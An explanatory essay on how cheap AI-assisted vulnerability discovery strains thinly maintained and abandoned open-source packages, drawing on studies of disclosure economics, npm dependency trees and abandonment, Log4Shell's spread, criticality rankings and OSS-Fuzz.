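# Neglected open-source dependencies and the economics of AI vulnerability hunting

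## Dependencies, maintainers and the case for expecting small projects to be hit hardest

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and reuse, usually for free. Most programs in use today contain a lot of it. A developer who needs to unpack a compressed file or open an encrypted connection rarely writes that code from scratch. She installs an existing package, which becomes a dependency because her program needs it to run. Packages depend on other packages, so one installation often pulls in several more that she didn't choose. Programmers call these transitive dependencies, and a flaw in one of them can become a flaw in the finished product.

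An open-source project's maintainers review changes, fix bugs and publish releases. Some are paid for this work, but many do it in their spare time. Some packages have only one maintainer, and others no longer have any.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do harm, for example by reading private data or running commands on someone else's machine. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability its own numbered entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Finding vulnerabilities used to require scarce experts, but AI systems built on large language models now do it cheaply. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new CVEs from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few entries name the tool that found the vulnerability, so nobody knows how much of the increase comes from AI, though the timing is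 consistent with AI contributing to it.

Checking the vulnerabilities AI finds, fixing them and getting the fixes installed still takes people's time, so it is natural to expect the projects with the fewest people to suffer most. The economic argument for this is much stronger in some parts than in others.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

An April 2026 post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after server software such as Kubernetes, divides handling a flaw into four stages: finding it, triaging it, fixing it, and installing the fix.

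Finding vulnerabilities can now be very simple. The post suggests that maintainers ask an AI agent to list the source files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then have it go through them one by one and write up the most serious problem in each. This produces a list of candidates, meaning possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet.

Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) write in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a maintainer may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code paths, work out whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions have the fault and try to reproduce it. According to the CNCF post, this takes hours to days per report, including reports that come to nothing. Typically, these describe an attack that works only for someone who already has full administrator rights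 and so doesn't need it.

Fixing a vulnerability involves writing a patch, testing it and publishing a release, often for several older versions as well. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not completely remove the flaw.

Everyone who runs the software has to install the fix themselves, and with a transitive dependency, the packages in between may have to update first. Installation is slow even for flaws that attackers are already using. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, while the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

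Backlogs currently form mostly at triage. By April, Kubernetes, which has more elaborate procedures than most projects, was already starting to fall behind on fixes as well. According to the CNCF post, the backlog will probably move to each later stage in turn.

Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them a fixed period to release a fix, usually 90 days, and publishes the details only when the fix is out or the period has ended. Until then, the flaw is under embargo. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers and passes them to the companies concerned, allows 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the Initiative's published cases and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Those reports went mostly to companies with staff, but volunteers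 get similar deadlines.

An embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw while it lasts. One older estimate puts the chance of independent rediscovery at about 5.7% a year, but it dates from when humans did the searching. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) describes a dozen people with the same tools finding the same problem at about the same time, and all reporting it. According to Lbath and colleagues, the Linux kernel's maintainers therefore now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public from the start.

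### Which projects, and hit in what way

"Small project" can mean either a thinly maintained project or one in the long tail, and the two are quite different. Well-staffed projects, such as Kubernetes and the Firefox browser, have several active maintainers, some of them paid. A thinly maintained project may be just as widely used but depends on one or a few mostly unpaid people. The compression tool XZ Utils is a well-known example. The long tail consists of the very many packages with few direct users, few or no active maintainers and hardly any outside scrutiny. A package in the tail can still reach many machines if a popular package depends on it.

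"Hit hardest" is ambiguous too. It can refer to how many flaws people find in a project, how many stay unfixed, or how many attackers exploit "in the wild", meaning in real attacks. A project can easily rank high on one count and low on another. The number of flaws found reflects how hard people looked as much as how bad the code is, so a clean record may only mean that nobody has searched. The number left unfixed depends on who is there to fix them. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk, while programmes that send few, carefully chosen reports reached 58 to 94%. The programmes differ in their targets and in the age and severity of the flaws, so the manner of reporting may not explain the gap. Exploitation is rare. By the end of 2025, the security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Pesoli and colleagues quote,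 could confirm attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. Which flaws are attacked depends on attackers' choices and can't be inferred from the other two counts.

### What a search is worth

For decades, most software was protected because few experts could find serious flaws, and they spent their time on browsers and phones, where a good find could bring in a fortune. Thomas Ptacek, who used to find and exploit vulnerabilities for a living, makes this point in his March 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. He says plenty of dull but important code has never been put through even an automated test. Once an AI agent can do the searching, he expects attackers to stop picking targets and "just aim at everything." Sistany reports that the computer scientist Adam Chlipala also attributes the old protection to allocation rather than technique, meaning that most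 code was safe because it wasn't worth an expert's time.

A short rule captures the idea. A finder searches a project when

chance of a find × value of a find > cost of the search.

Value here means whatever the finder gains from a vulnerability, such as a reward payment, a reputation, a sale to a broker or the proceeds of a crime. For a company searching code it uses itself, the value is the damage it avoids.

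In a hypothetical example, a search of a popular library has only a 0.3 chance of finding a vulnerability because the library has had years of scrutiny, but a find is worth $100,000. A search of a small package that nobody has ever looked at has a 0.6 chance, and a find is worth $500.

| | Popular library | Small package |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of one search | $30,000 | $300 |
| Gain or loss if a search costs $20,000 | +$10,000 | −$19,700 |
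| Gain or loss if a search costs $100 | +$29,900 | +$200 |

At $20,000 a search, a sensible finder searches the library but not the package, although the package is twice as likely to contain a vulnerability. The package becomes worth searching when the price falls to $300, even though its code, its users and its absent maintainer are the same as before. At $100, both are worth searching. As an example of real prices, Pesoli and colleagues cite an Anthropic campaign of a thousand AI runs that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

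If there are 10,000 small packages like this one, searching them all would cost $1 million and yield 6,000 flaws, worth $3 million to the finders. If triage takes four hours per flaw, the maintainers face 24,000 hours of work, roughly twelve years for one person working full time. At $100 an hour, that would come to $2.4 million, more than double what the finders spent, before anyone has written or released a fix.

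This calculation understates the work of checking because it leaves out reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. When Anthropic searched Firefox in early 2026, it sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22, about one in five, counted as vulnerabilities. At that rate the 6,000 flaws would arrive among 30,000 reports, which would take sixty working years to check. The ratio may be better elsewhere. Ptacek describes an Anthropic researcher, Nicholas Carlini, who feeds every report back to the model to check and ends up with a success rate close to 100%. Finders who skip such a step save a little money but leave someone else to spend four hours checking each false report.

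Spread evenly over 10,000 packages, the 24,000 hours come to only 2.4 hours each, which an active maintainer could manage on a Saturday. But many packages in the long tail have no active maintainer, and nobody will spend even four hours on them, so known flaws go unfixed.

Thinly maintained projects have the opposite problem, because the work falls on very few people. Suppose one volunteer with five spare hours a week maintains the popular library, and a hundred finders each pay $100 to search it. If they find different flaws, the volunteer receives about thirty reports, which take 120 hours to triage, or 24 weeks of spare time. The usual 90-day embargo ends after 13 weeks. A paid team would triage the same reports in a week or two. On this reasoning, the tail should have the largest share of flaws left unfixed, and thinly maintained projects should have the heaviest load per person.

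Competition over famous targets also pushes finders toward smaller packages. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that when everyone asks the same few models the same question, everyone gets the same answer, and a find that others share is worth next to nothing. AISLE sells its own AI tools for finding flaws, so it has a reason to play down what a generic model can do, but the arithmetic supports its argument. If a hundred finders with identical tools succeed or fail together and only one gets paid, each can expect a hundredth of the library's $30,000, or $300, which is what the small package offers someone searching it alone.

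### Who pays for the rest

Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of a campaign into five parts: generating candidates, validating them, showing what harm they could do, preparing a fix, and the recipient's work of reviewing and shipping it. AI has cut the first cost enormously and the others much less. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validating the 112 Firefox reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000, assuming half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour. That is the same order of magnitude as a model bill or well above it. They offer the estimate as an order-of-magnitude check, since neither company has published the real hours.

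The finder pays for the candidate vulnerabilities, but the maintainer has to review them, release fixes, and do whatever work the finder left undone. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the decision. In a 2007 Microsoft blog post titled *attackers vuln finders and exploits it just aint fair*, David LeBlanc complained that a finder spends a few thousand dollars at most while the costs to others are out of all proportion. The finder's cost has since fallen, in good cases, to a few hundred dollars or less.

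People who find vulnerabilities are rewarded when they report them, whether or not a fix ever reaches users. They get a credit in the catalogue and perhaps a payment or a headline number for a product launch. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security firm SRLabs, gives a small example of how this affects maintainers. Contributors to OpenSC, a smart card library, discussed replacing a C function because it kept attracting automated reports. One observer read the change as a way to stop the reports rather than a repair the maintainers thought their users needed, which would mean the maintainers were doing work for the reporters' benefit.

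A company that runs a reward programme can discourage spam reports by changing its terms. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such a programme, in which researchers join when their expected payoff covers the cost of searching and the recipient bears the cost of triage. The paper works out how friction in the reporting system (anything that makes spam reports take more effort to send) affects the recipient's profit. A volunteer project has no rewards to adjust, so it can do little except add friction.

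Users have something to lose from a flaw in a library, but each has little incentive to pay for the repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thousand companies use a library, that a flaw in it would cost each of them $500 on average, and that fixing it would take $5,000 of labour. Together they stand to lose $500,000, far more than the repair would cost. But a company that paid for the repair alone would spend $5,000 to save $500, and each gets the repaired version for free if another company pays, so they wait. If the library is a transitive dependency, a company may not even know it uses it. Pesoli and colleagues observe that many companies depend critically on open-source code and contribute unevenly to its upkeep. They worry that the current enthusiasm for AI-assisted security will fade like a marketing trend, leaving maintainers as short of money as before but with more reports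 to read.

### Reasons to doubt it

The argument assumes that a flaw in a small package is valuable to somebody, but it often isn't to attackers, who want many victims or a few rich ones. Most packages in the long tail offer neither. Attackers also take the easiest way in. In Verizon's 2025 figures, again as cited by Pesoli and colleagues, they got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches and with stolen or abused credentials in 22%. Somebody who wants to tamper with a package may do better to steal its maintainer's password than to search its code. Ptacek predicts that neglected targets will together be worth attacking, because printers, routers and hospital systems were always a way in and only the price of expert attention kept attackers away. In the records so far, though, the time from a flaw's publication to an attack has not shortened noticeably, and Lbath and colleagues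 found no source that ties a measurable share of intrusions to AI.

Much of the code in the tail is also unreachable, meaning that the program that includes it never runs the vulnerable part. A web shop that uses one date function from a large utility package is in no danger from a flaw in the package's file handling. Tools such as govulncheck, for Go programs, test for this automatically, and the CNCF post recommends them for deciding what can wait. Unreachability considerably weakens the case for alarm, but it helps users more than maintainers, who can't see how thousands of strangers call their code and have to deal with the reports anyway.

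The most important objection for the future, which Sistany takes seriously, is that the same tools can write the fixes. Research systems now produce plausible patches, which stop the known attack and pass the existing tests, for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. But someone has already located these flaws and can reproduce them, which makes them the easiest kind to repair. Sistany thinks the expensive parts are judging what a change might break, adapting the fix to older versions, and timing a release around customers' upgrades. He concedes that he has argued this rather than measured it, and that his argument fails if writing the patch turns out to be the main cost.

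For a one-person project with a simple flaw, writing the patch may well be most of the work, so AI could help a lot. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one AI-assisted programme. But if a package is abandoned, even a perfect patch may never be released, because only someone with publishing rights can release it. Access to AI tools also matters, and Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a digital divide between developers who can pay for them and those who can't.

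Early counts of reported flaws also run against the expectation that small projects will be hit hardest. Vulnerability entries that vendors and projects file about their own software rose 2.8 times in the first ten months of 2026, while entries from third parties such as researchers and reward programmes rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. Six issuers account for two thirds of the whole increase, including Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and the Linux kernel, which are not neglected. GitHub is also one of the six, and it files entries for open-source projects of every size, so we can't tell from these counts how small projects have fared.

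### Whether the flaws run out

All of this assumes that finding flaws is good if someone fixes them. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, doubted even that in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper he presented in 2004 and published the following year. The paper weighs whether an honest finder should report a flaw or keep quiet about it.

If she reports it, the maintainers publish a fix and the whole world learns about the hole, attackers included. Because people install fixes slowly, attacks follow, at a cost he calls C-public. If she keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again and there is no cost at all. But an attacker may rediscover it and exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost C-private, before it comes to light and the public attacks start anyway. With p for the chance of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected damage only if

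p × (C-private + C-public) > C-public.

This condition is hard to meet. If the secret phase does as much damage as the public one, p has to exceed 50%. If it does a tenth as much, which is closer to what Rescorla thought plausible, p has to exceed 91%.

The more flaws a program has, the less likely a given one is to be rediscovered. If it has a hundred and finders will eventually turn up ninety, any one of those is likely to be found again. If it has a million, a given flaw will probably never be found twice, and fixing it leaves the program about as dangerous as before. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that the supply of flaws was running down. He took vulnerabilities published between 1997 and 2002 in ICAT, a US government database, grouped them by the year the faulty code first shipped, and checked whether discoveries declined as the code aged. Only one of the four yearly groups, 1999,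 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, a method he knew to be biased towards showing a decline, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, though the data were also consistent with no decline.

Rescorla concluded that the effort going into finding flaws had no proven benefit, and suggested moving some of it into recovery and faster patching. Faster patching lowers C-public in his formula, which strengthens the case for reporting flaws. He limited his claim to new instances of known types of flaw and did not rule out the value of research on finding flaws automatically. Thor Lancelot Simon, a critic on a cryptography mailing list, objected that in his experience different people keep finding the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

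*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, asks whether software becomes more secure with age and finds that it did in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers care unusually much about security. The public database was unreliable about which old versions contained a flaw, so flaws could look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead used the project's change history to date each flaw by the code that introduced it. They counted 140 vulnerabilities over 7.5 years. Of these, 87 had been there from the start of the study, and reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Their best-fitting model implied that about two thirds of the original flaws had been found. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

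They said they could not measure how hard people were looking, and fading interest in OpenBSD would also have reduced reports. Counts do seem to follow effort in other projects. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of fixes in Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them. Still, later work supports the finding. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD series to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, though there were no clear signs that today's programmers write safer code. Other theorists hold that the supply of vulnerabilities is, for practical purposes, unlimited. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews their side and adds a formal proof.

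*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) accounts for the flaws that new code brings. In its model, the stock of hidden flaws grows as people introduce them and shrinks as people discover them, and discovery is faster when the stock is larger or the tools are better. To use invented numbers, if programmers add ten flaws a year and finders discover 5% of the hidden stock each year, the stock settles at 200, since 5% of 200 is ten. If AI then makes finding ten times as fast, discoveries jump to about 100 a year, the hidden stock falls towards 20, and the yearly number of finds drops back to ten. Better tools therefore lead to a surge of discoveries and then a much safer program, provided that somebody repairs the flaws. An old package that nobody edits any more gains almost no new flaws, so its hidden stock can run out, but if nobody is there to make repairs, the discovered flaws remain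 in the code.

Mass AI finding raises p, because finders using the same models find the same flaws, and a higher p favours reporting. It may also raise C-public, which would count against reporting. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI built working attacks from published fixes within hours, though attack records don't show that speed yet. They also counted the severe flaws found each month that had been in the code for a decade or longer, where they could establish its age. From July to October 2026, the monthly count was six to eleven times the 2025 level, and they see "no sign of exhaustion so far." But a surge in finds would look like this early on whether or not the stock of flaws is finite, and outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2 to 3% of entries, so these figures aren't yet enough to choose between Rescorla's view and Ozment and Schechter's.

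Rescorla also assumed, in the finder's favour, that a fix comes out on the day the flaw becomes public. That was reasonable for Windows or OpenBSD. An abandoned package gets no fix, so publication starts the attacks, and the number of vulnerable machines falls only as fast as users notice the warning and remove the package.

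## npm: how much software rests on neglected packages

The harm an abandoned package can do depends on how many programs still use it. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for npm, the registry where JavaScript developers get packages. Anyone with an account can publish there with a single command, and by September 2023 it held nearly four million packages.

### What one installation brings in

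Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, use a small package called dom-typer as an example:

```
dom-typer
├── marked
└── @babel/polyfill
    ├── core-js
    └── regenerator-runtime
```

dom-typer depends directly on two packages, but installing it also installs four others. If core-js has a flaw, its maintainer has to release a fix, and @babel/polyfill has to accept the new version before dom-typer can benefit. The second step is often unnecessary in npm because developers can specify a range of versions. A dependency written as ^1.4.2 accepts every later release below 2.0.0, so a fix numbered 1.4.3 can be installed automatically. But many developers freeze their whole dependency tree in a lock file so that every machine runs the same code, and then they don't get the fix until somebody regenerates the file.

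*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured dependency trees across the whole npm registry as it stood in April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages. On average, installing a package brought in about 80 others, and about 40 people had the right to publish new versions of those. Zimmermann and colleagues call this implicit trust, because npm ran each package's installation scripts with the user's rights, and any package in a running program could read files and use the network.

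Averages overstate how many maintainers a typical popular package relies on. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on an average of 20 maintainers each, but only about 30% relied on more than ten. A small share of packages with large dependency trees raise the average, including 643 popular packages that each relied on over a hundred maintainers.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured each package's reach, the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, a fifth to a quarter of the registry. More than half the registry depended on packages run by twenty maintainers, chosen for the greatest combined reach. The main worry in 2019 was that attackers would take over those maintainers' accounts, but a flaw in one of their packages spreads through the same dependencies. Few people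 are available to deal with such a flaw, since the average package had 1.35 maintainers over its lifetime and the 5,000 most popular averaged 2.83.

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, disputes npm's reputation as the worst case. He resolved the dependency trees of 50 heavily used projects in each of ten registries and divided the number of transitive dependencies by the number of direct ones. The ratio averaged 4.3 for npm and 24.7 for Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Outliers raise the Maven average (one project reached 198.5), and npm's ratio is low partly because Arafat counted tools that only a package's own developers need, which adds many direct dependencies. The trees are nearly the same size, at about 84 packages for npm and 80 for Maven. Java developers choose only about five of those 80 packages themselves and the rest are installed automatically,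 so they probably know less about what they run than npm developers do.

AI coding tools seem to be making dependency trees larger. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a guest post published by the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports on a survey of 308 people who work on security. Of the organisations and projects they came from, 60% said such tools had increased their external dependencies and 16% said the opposite. Teams reviewed transitive dependencies only about half the time. The post's writer runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

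### How many packages have lost their maintainers

By simple measures, many packages look neglected. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found that about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages, or 62%, had released nothing for a year. For PyPI, the Python registry, *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites a study in which 75.9% of packages scored zero out of ten on OpenSSF's "Maintained" measure. That score depends on recent commits and replies to issues, and a project needs about one commit a week over 90 days for full marks.

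Neither measure distinguishes neglected packages from finished ones. Many npm packages are a few lines long, and their maintainers may have left them alone because nothing needs changing.

Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues designed a stricter test in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, presented in 2025. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, for example by archiving the repository, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years with no activity. They applied the test to 28,100 packages that had reached 10,000 downloads in at least one month between 2015 and 2020, and found that 4,108, or 15%, were abandoned.

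The true share could well be higher. Before applying the test, Miller and colleagues set aside 7,124 popular packages that had never been active enough to judge. If all of them were abandoned, the share would be 32%. The test could also detect abandonment only in the middle two years of the study, because it needs two years of data on either side.

The abandoned packages had about as many downloads at their peak, and about as many GitHub stars, as the others. The 2019 study also found no sign that popular packages are abandoned less often.

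Miller and colleagues then traced a random sample of GitHub projects to see how users reacted. They estimate that 78,000 active projects depended directly on one of the abandoned packages when its maintenance ended. Only 18% of the sampled projects ever removed the package, after 13.5 months on average. By comparison, 44% of projects in a similar sample installed a security fix when they had to do it by hand, after 8.5 months on average. These figures exclude companies' private code and projects that get the package only through another one.

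Dependent projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package at any given time if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping. Many maintainers stop without saying so, and users have to guess from the date of the last commit.

*What About Our Bug?*, a more recent study, followed 30,340 bug reports to 500 of the most depended-upon npm packages and found maintainers generally responsive, with a median responsiveness of 70% per project. That doesn't conflict with the 15% abandonment rate, because the 500 are a small and unusually visible part of the 28,100. In *Designing Abandabot*, a follow-up based on interviews with 22 maintainers, the interviewees said losing a dependency can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how deeply the package is built into their code, how important its function is, whether there are alternatives, and outside pressures.

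Many packages that haven't been abandoned have only one maintainer. *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (2024), by Frank Nagle and colleagues for the Linux Foundation and Harvard, draws on more than 12 million observations of open-source libraries in the production software of over 10,000 companies. Among the 50 most used projects outside npm, 17% had a single developer who wrote more than 80% of the past year's commits, and 40% had one or two developers who did. Commit counts don't show who reviews the code or who gets a salary for it, so some of these projects may be safer than they look. Still, in two out of five of these heavily used projects, one or two departures would remove most of the people who know the code.

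### Log4Shell, or how a flaw travels

In December 2021, a flaw known as Log4Shell became public in log4j, a Java library that programs use to log their activity. The library treated certain text in log messages as an instruction to fetch something from elsewhere. An attacker could run code on a server just by getting a program there to log a specially written line, for instance by typing it into a login form.

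Google's Open Source Insights team searched Maven Central for packages that depended on the affected log4j code. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the team found almost 36,000, or 8% of the registry, compared with an average of 2% for other flaws. Google later cut the count to just over 17,000, or 4%, because the first one included packages that used only log4j-api, a companion library without the flaw.

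Most of these packages used log4j only indirectly. According to Security Affairs' *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*, about 7,000 of those in the first count used it directly. For more than 80%, the flaw was more than one level down, and for a majority it was five levels down. For some it was nine levels down, according to the same Google post, quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)* (corbet, 2021). These depths are for the larger count, so the distribution for log4j-core alone may differ a little.

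The log4j developers released a fix within days, though it contained a second flaw that needed another release. Getting the repaired version into the software that depended on log4j took much longer. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) reports that the share of affected libraries took 308 days to halve. The share fell fastest among direct dependents and more slowly the deeper the flaw sat in the dependency tree. Of the affected versions examined, 94% were not direct dependents, so most fixes depended on someone else updating first. Fifteen months after the discovery, 392 of 9,220 Maven projects on GitHub still had a vulnerable log4j in their dependency trees.

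Ordinary fixes move more slowly from one package to the next than the fix for Log4Shell, an emergency that made the front pages. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that packages that depend directly on a vulnerable one took a median of 151 days to adopt a fix that was already available. If five packages in a row each took that long, the fix would need about two years to reach the last one.

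A developer at the top of a chain can get the fix sooner by telling her build tool to use the repaired version, whatever versions the packages in between specify. Brian Fox, whose company Sonatype runs Maven Central, told Cybersecurity Dive that modern tools make this fairly easy, provided the new version is compatible and the organisation knows it uses log4j. Many organisations didn't know, and Fox said companies were "still trying to build their inventory before they start to react." More than 40% of those downloading log4j were still fetching vulnerable versions.

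npm's version ranges would have helped here. Miller and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of security fixes in their npm sample would have reached dependents automatically. The speed of repair in npm therefore depends more on whether the flawed package's own maintainer releases a fix, which is why abandonment matters so much there.

### Whether the flawed code ever runs

All the counts so far treat a program as exposed if a flawed package is anywhere in its dependency tree. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that up to 40% of npm packages rely on known vulnerable code. Robinson and colleagues checked the exact versions in the trees of 1.08 million randomly chosen packages and found at least one known flaw in 21.6% of the trees. The studies counted differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that npm got safer. Zimmermann's list included warnings about malicious packages that could never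 get a fix. Robinson's sample excluded about 400,000 packages that had disappeared from the registry or were marked there as deprecated or malicious, and some of the most neglected were probably among them.

The main objection to both numbers is that much of the flawed code is unreachable. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem* (2023), Mir, Keshani and Proksch examined three million recent Maven packages. They first counted packages with a known flaw anywhere in their dependency trees, as others had, and found that almost a third had one. They then traced the function calls from each package and found that less than 1% of all the packages could reach the flawed code.

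The evidence for npm is thinner. Elizalde Zapata and colleagues examined 60 JavaScript projects affected by three severe flaws in 2018. Among projects that had not updated, as many as 73% were safe because they didn't use the vulnerable function. The study is small, but like the work of Mir and colleagues, it indicates that a plain count from the dependency tree considerably overstates the danger to users.

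The size of the overstatement is uncertain because call tracing can miss paths, especially in JavaScript, where programs often choose which function to call while running. A tool that only reads the code can't follow those choices. *Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) traced calls inside 50 widely used JavaScript and Python packages, and in a fifth of them its tool resolved fewer than 60% of the internal calls. When such a tool reports code as unreachable, it may only have missed the calls that lead there.

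Podder and colleagues also looked up functions that past security fixes had changed. Their call maps contained 15 of these, and outside code could reach all 15 through the package's public interface. So programs that use a package can usually reach its flawed function, but they differ in whether they call it. Log4Shell was dangerous partly because nearly every program that uses a logging library calls its logging function, often on text that strangers have typed. A flaw in a rarely used option of the same library would have been present in just as many programs but exposed very few of them. The study of Log4Shell's persistence likewise suggests that packages deeper in a dependency chain are less likely to execute the vulnerable code.

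Accounting for reachability reduces the share of exposed packages from a third to less than 1%. Most users can therefore ignore most warnings, but it is hard to pick out the few that matter. Even 1% of three million packages would be 30,000.

The exposure is also concentrated. Robinson and colleagues found about 2.15 million cases of a known flaw in a package's dependency tree, and 23 flaws accounted for half of them. Removing the 200 most common flaws would clear 93% of the cases and leave 74% of the affected packages with no known flaw. A small team could work through 200 flaws, but these are only the ones people had already found, in packages they had already examined. The concentration may fall if AI tools search the packages no one has examined.

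Maintainers have usually fixed known npm flaws soon after someone noticed them, but long after the faulty code first shipped. Robinson and colleagues put the median time from the first vulnerable release to the fix at 59 months. In 83% of cases the fix came out before the public notice, and about 7% had no fix. Most maintainers who were told of a problem seem to have fixed it before it became public, which is how coordinated disclosure is meant to work.

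### How the rankings choose "critical" packages

Nobody can fund or test millions of packages, so programmes that test or pay for open-source code, such as OSS-Fuzz and Alpha-Omega, have to choose among them. One common guide is the OpenSSF criticality score, devised by Arya, Brown and Pike. *Towards a Critical Open-Source Software Database* (2023) describes it as a measure of a project's influence and importance, from 0 to 1.

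The formula, as first published, combines ten signals. Each signal S has a weight w and a ceiling T:

score = (1 / sum of all w) × sum of [ w × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ]

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 dependents to 100 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The ceiling limits how large any one signal can get. The table applies the formula to two invented projects.

| Signal | Weight | Ceiling | Quiet package | Busy project |
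|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since creation | 1 | 120 | 120 | 24 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 48 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 300 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Commits per week | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0 | 500 |
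| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Dependents | 2 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| **Score** | | | **0.28** | **0.72** |

The quiet package has a thousand times as many dependents and gets well under half the score. Seven of the ten signals rise with the number of people working on a project or how active they are, and one subtracts points for a lack of updates. This works for finding large, active projects that matter, but it pushes neglected packages down the list. The original method also estimated dependents by counting how often commit messages mention the project, and developers seldom mention a package they don't know they use.

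Census III ranks packages by how often they turn up when security firms scan companies' software. Some of its lists count transitive dependencies, and the rankings ignore development activity, so a dormant package can rank high. npm packages have separate lists because the many small ones would otherwise crowd out everything else. The data covers only companies that have their code scanned, and mostly libraries that go into applications, so a tool that comes with the operating system, such as XZ Utils, can easily be missing. Each list is also limited to 500 packages.

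Podder and colleagues propose a different ranking, which multiplies a measure of how complex and central a function is by the logarithm of its package's number of dependents. They designed it to find what they call hidden amplifiers, packages with fewer than 50 functions but more than 50,000 dependents. Of the 50 packages they examined, 12 qualified. One, called inherits, has 23 lines of code and 1.19 million dependents. Another, ms, converts times such as "2 days" into milliseconds. In 2017 it had a flaw that let an attacker stall a program with a carefully chosen input, and no standard tool had marked the package as risky beforehand.

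Their own test gives the idea only modest support. They took ten packages with known flaws in their dependency trees, ranked the functions in each tree, and checked whether the top three belonged to a dependency with a documented vulnerability. Ranking by dependents alone was right 20% of the time, compared with 43% for the combined score and 50% for code complexity alone. Ten trees are too few to settle much, but the number of dependents seems to indicate how far a flaw would spread and to be a poor guide to where the flaws are. A package of 23 lines also has little room for a flaw. None of the three rankings accounts for whether anybody still maintains the code.

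*An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) notes that such scores, based on dependencies and popularity, may not fit what Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public funder, means by foundational technology. It calls for more research on how funders use the idea of criticality.

Even with perfect data, a ranking's cut-off limits how many abandoned packages it can include. A list of 500 npm packages, all drawn from the 4,108 that Miller and colleagues found abandoned, would still omit about seven in eight of them.

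## OSS-Fuzz: automated testing for selected projects

OSS-Fuzz is a free service that Google has run since 2016 to find bugs in open-source projects. It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Machines do most of the searching and the reports eventually become public, so OSS-Fuzz offers the longest record of what happens when finding bugs takes little human effort. But Google chooses which projects may join, and neglected projects are not among those it chooses.

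### From random bytes to a bug report

*Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the inventors of fuzzing fed random strings to 88 programs in the early 1990s and crashed more than 24% of them. Purely random input seldom gets far into a modern program, because the program rejects it at the first check. OSS-Fuzz uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which gets further by using the results of each attempt to choose later inputs.

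Somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that takes bytes from the fuzzer, converts them into the input the code under test expects, and calls that code. For an image library, the harness might pass the bytes to the function that opens a picture. The developer can also supply a few valid pictures as starting inputs.

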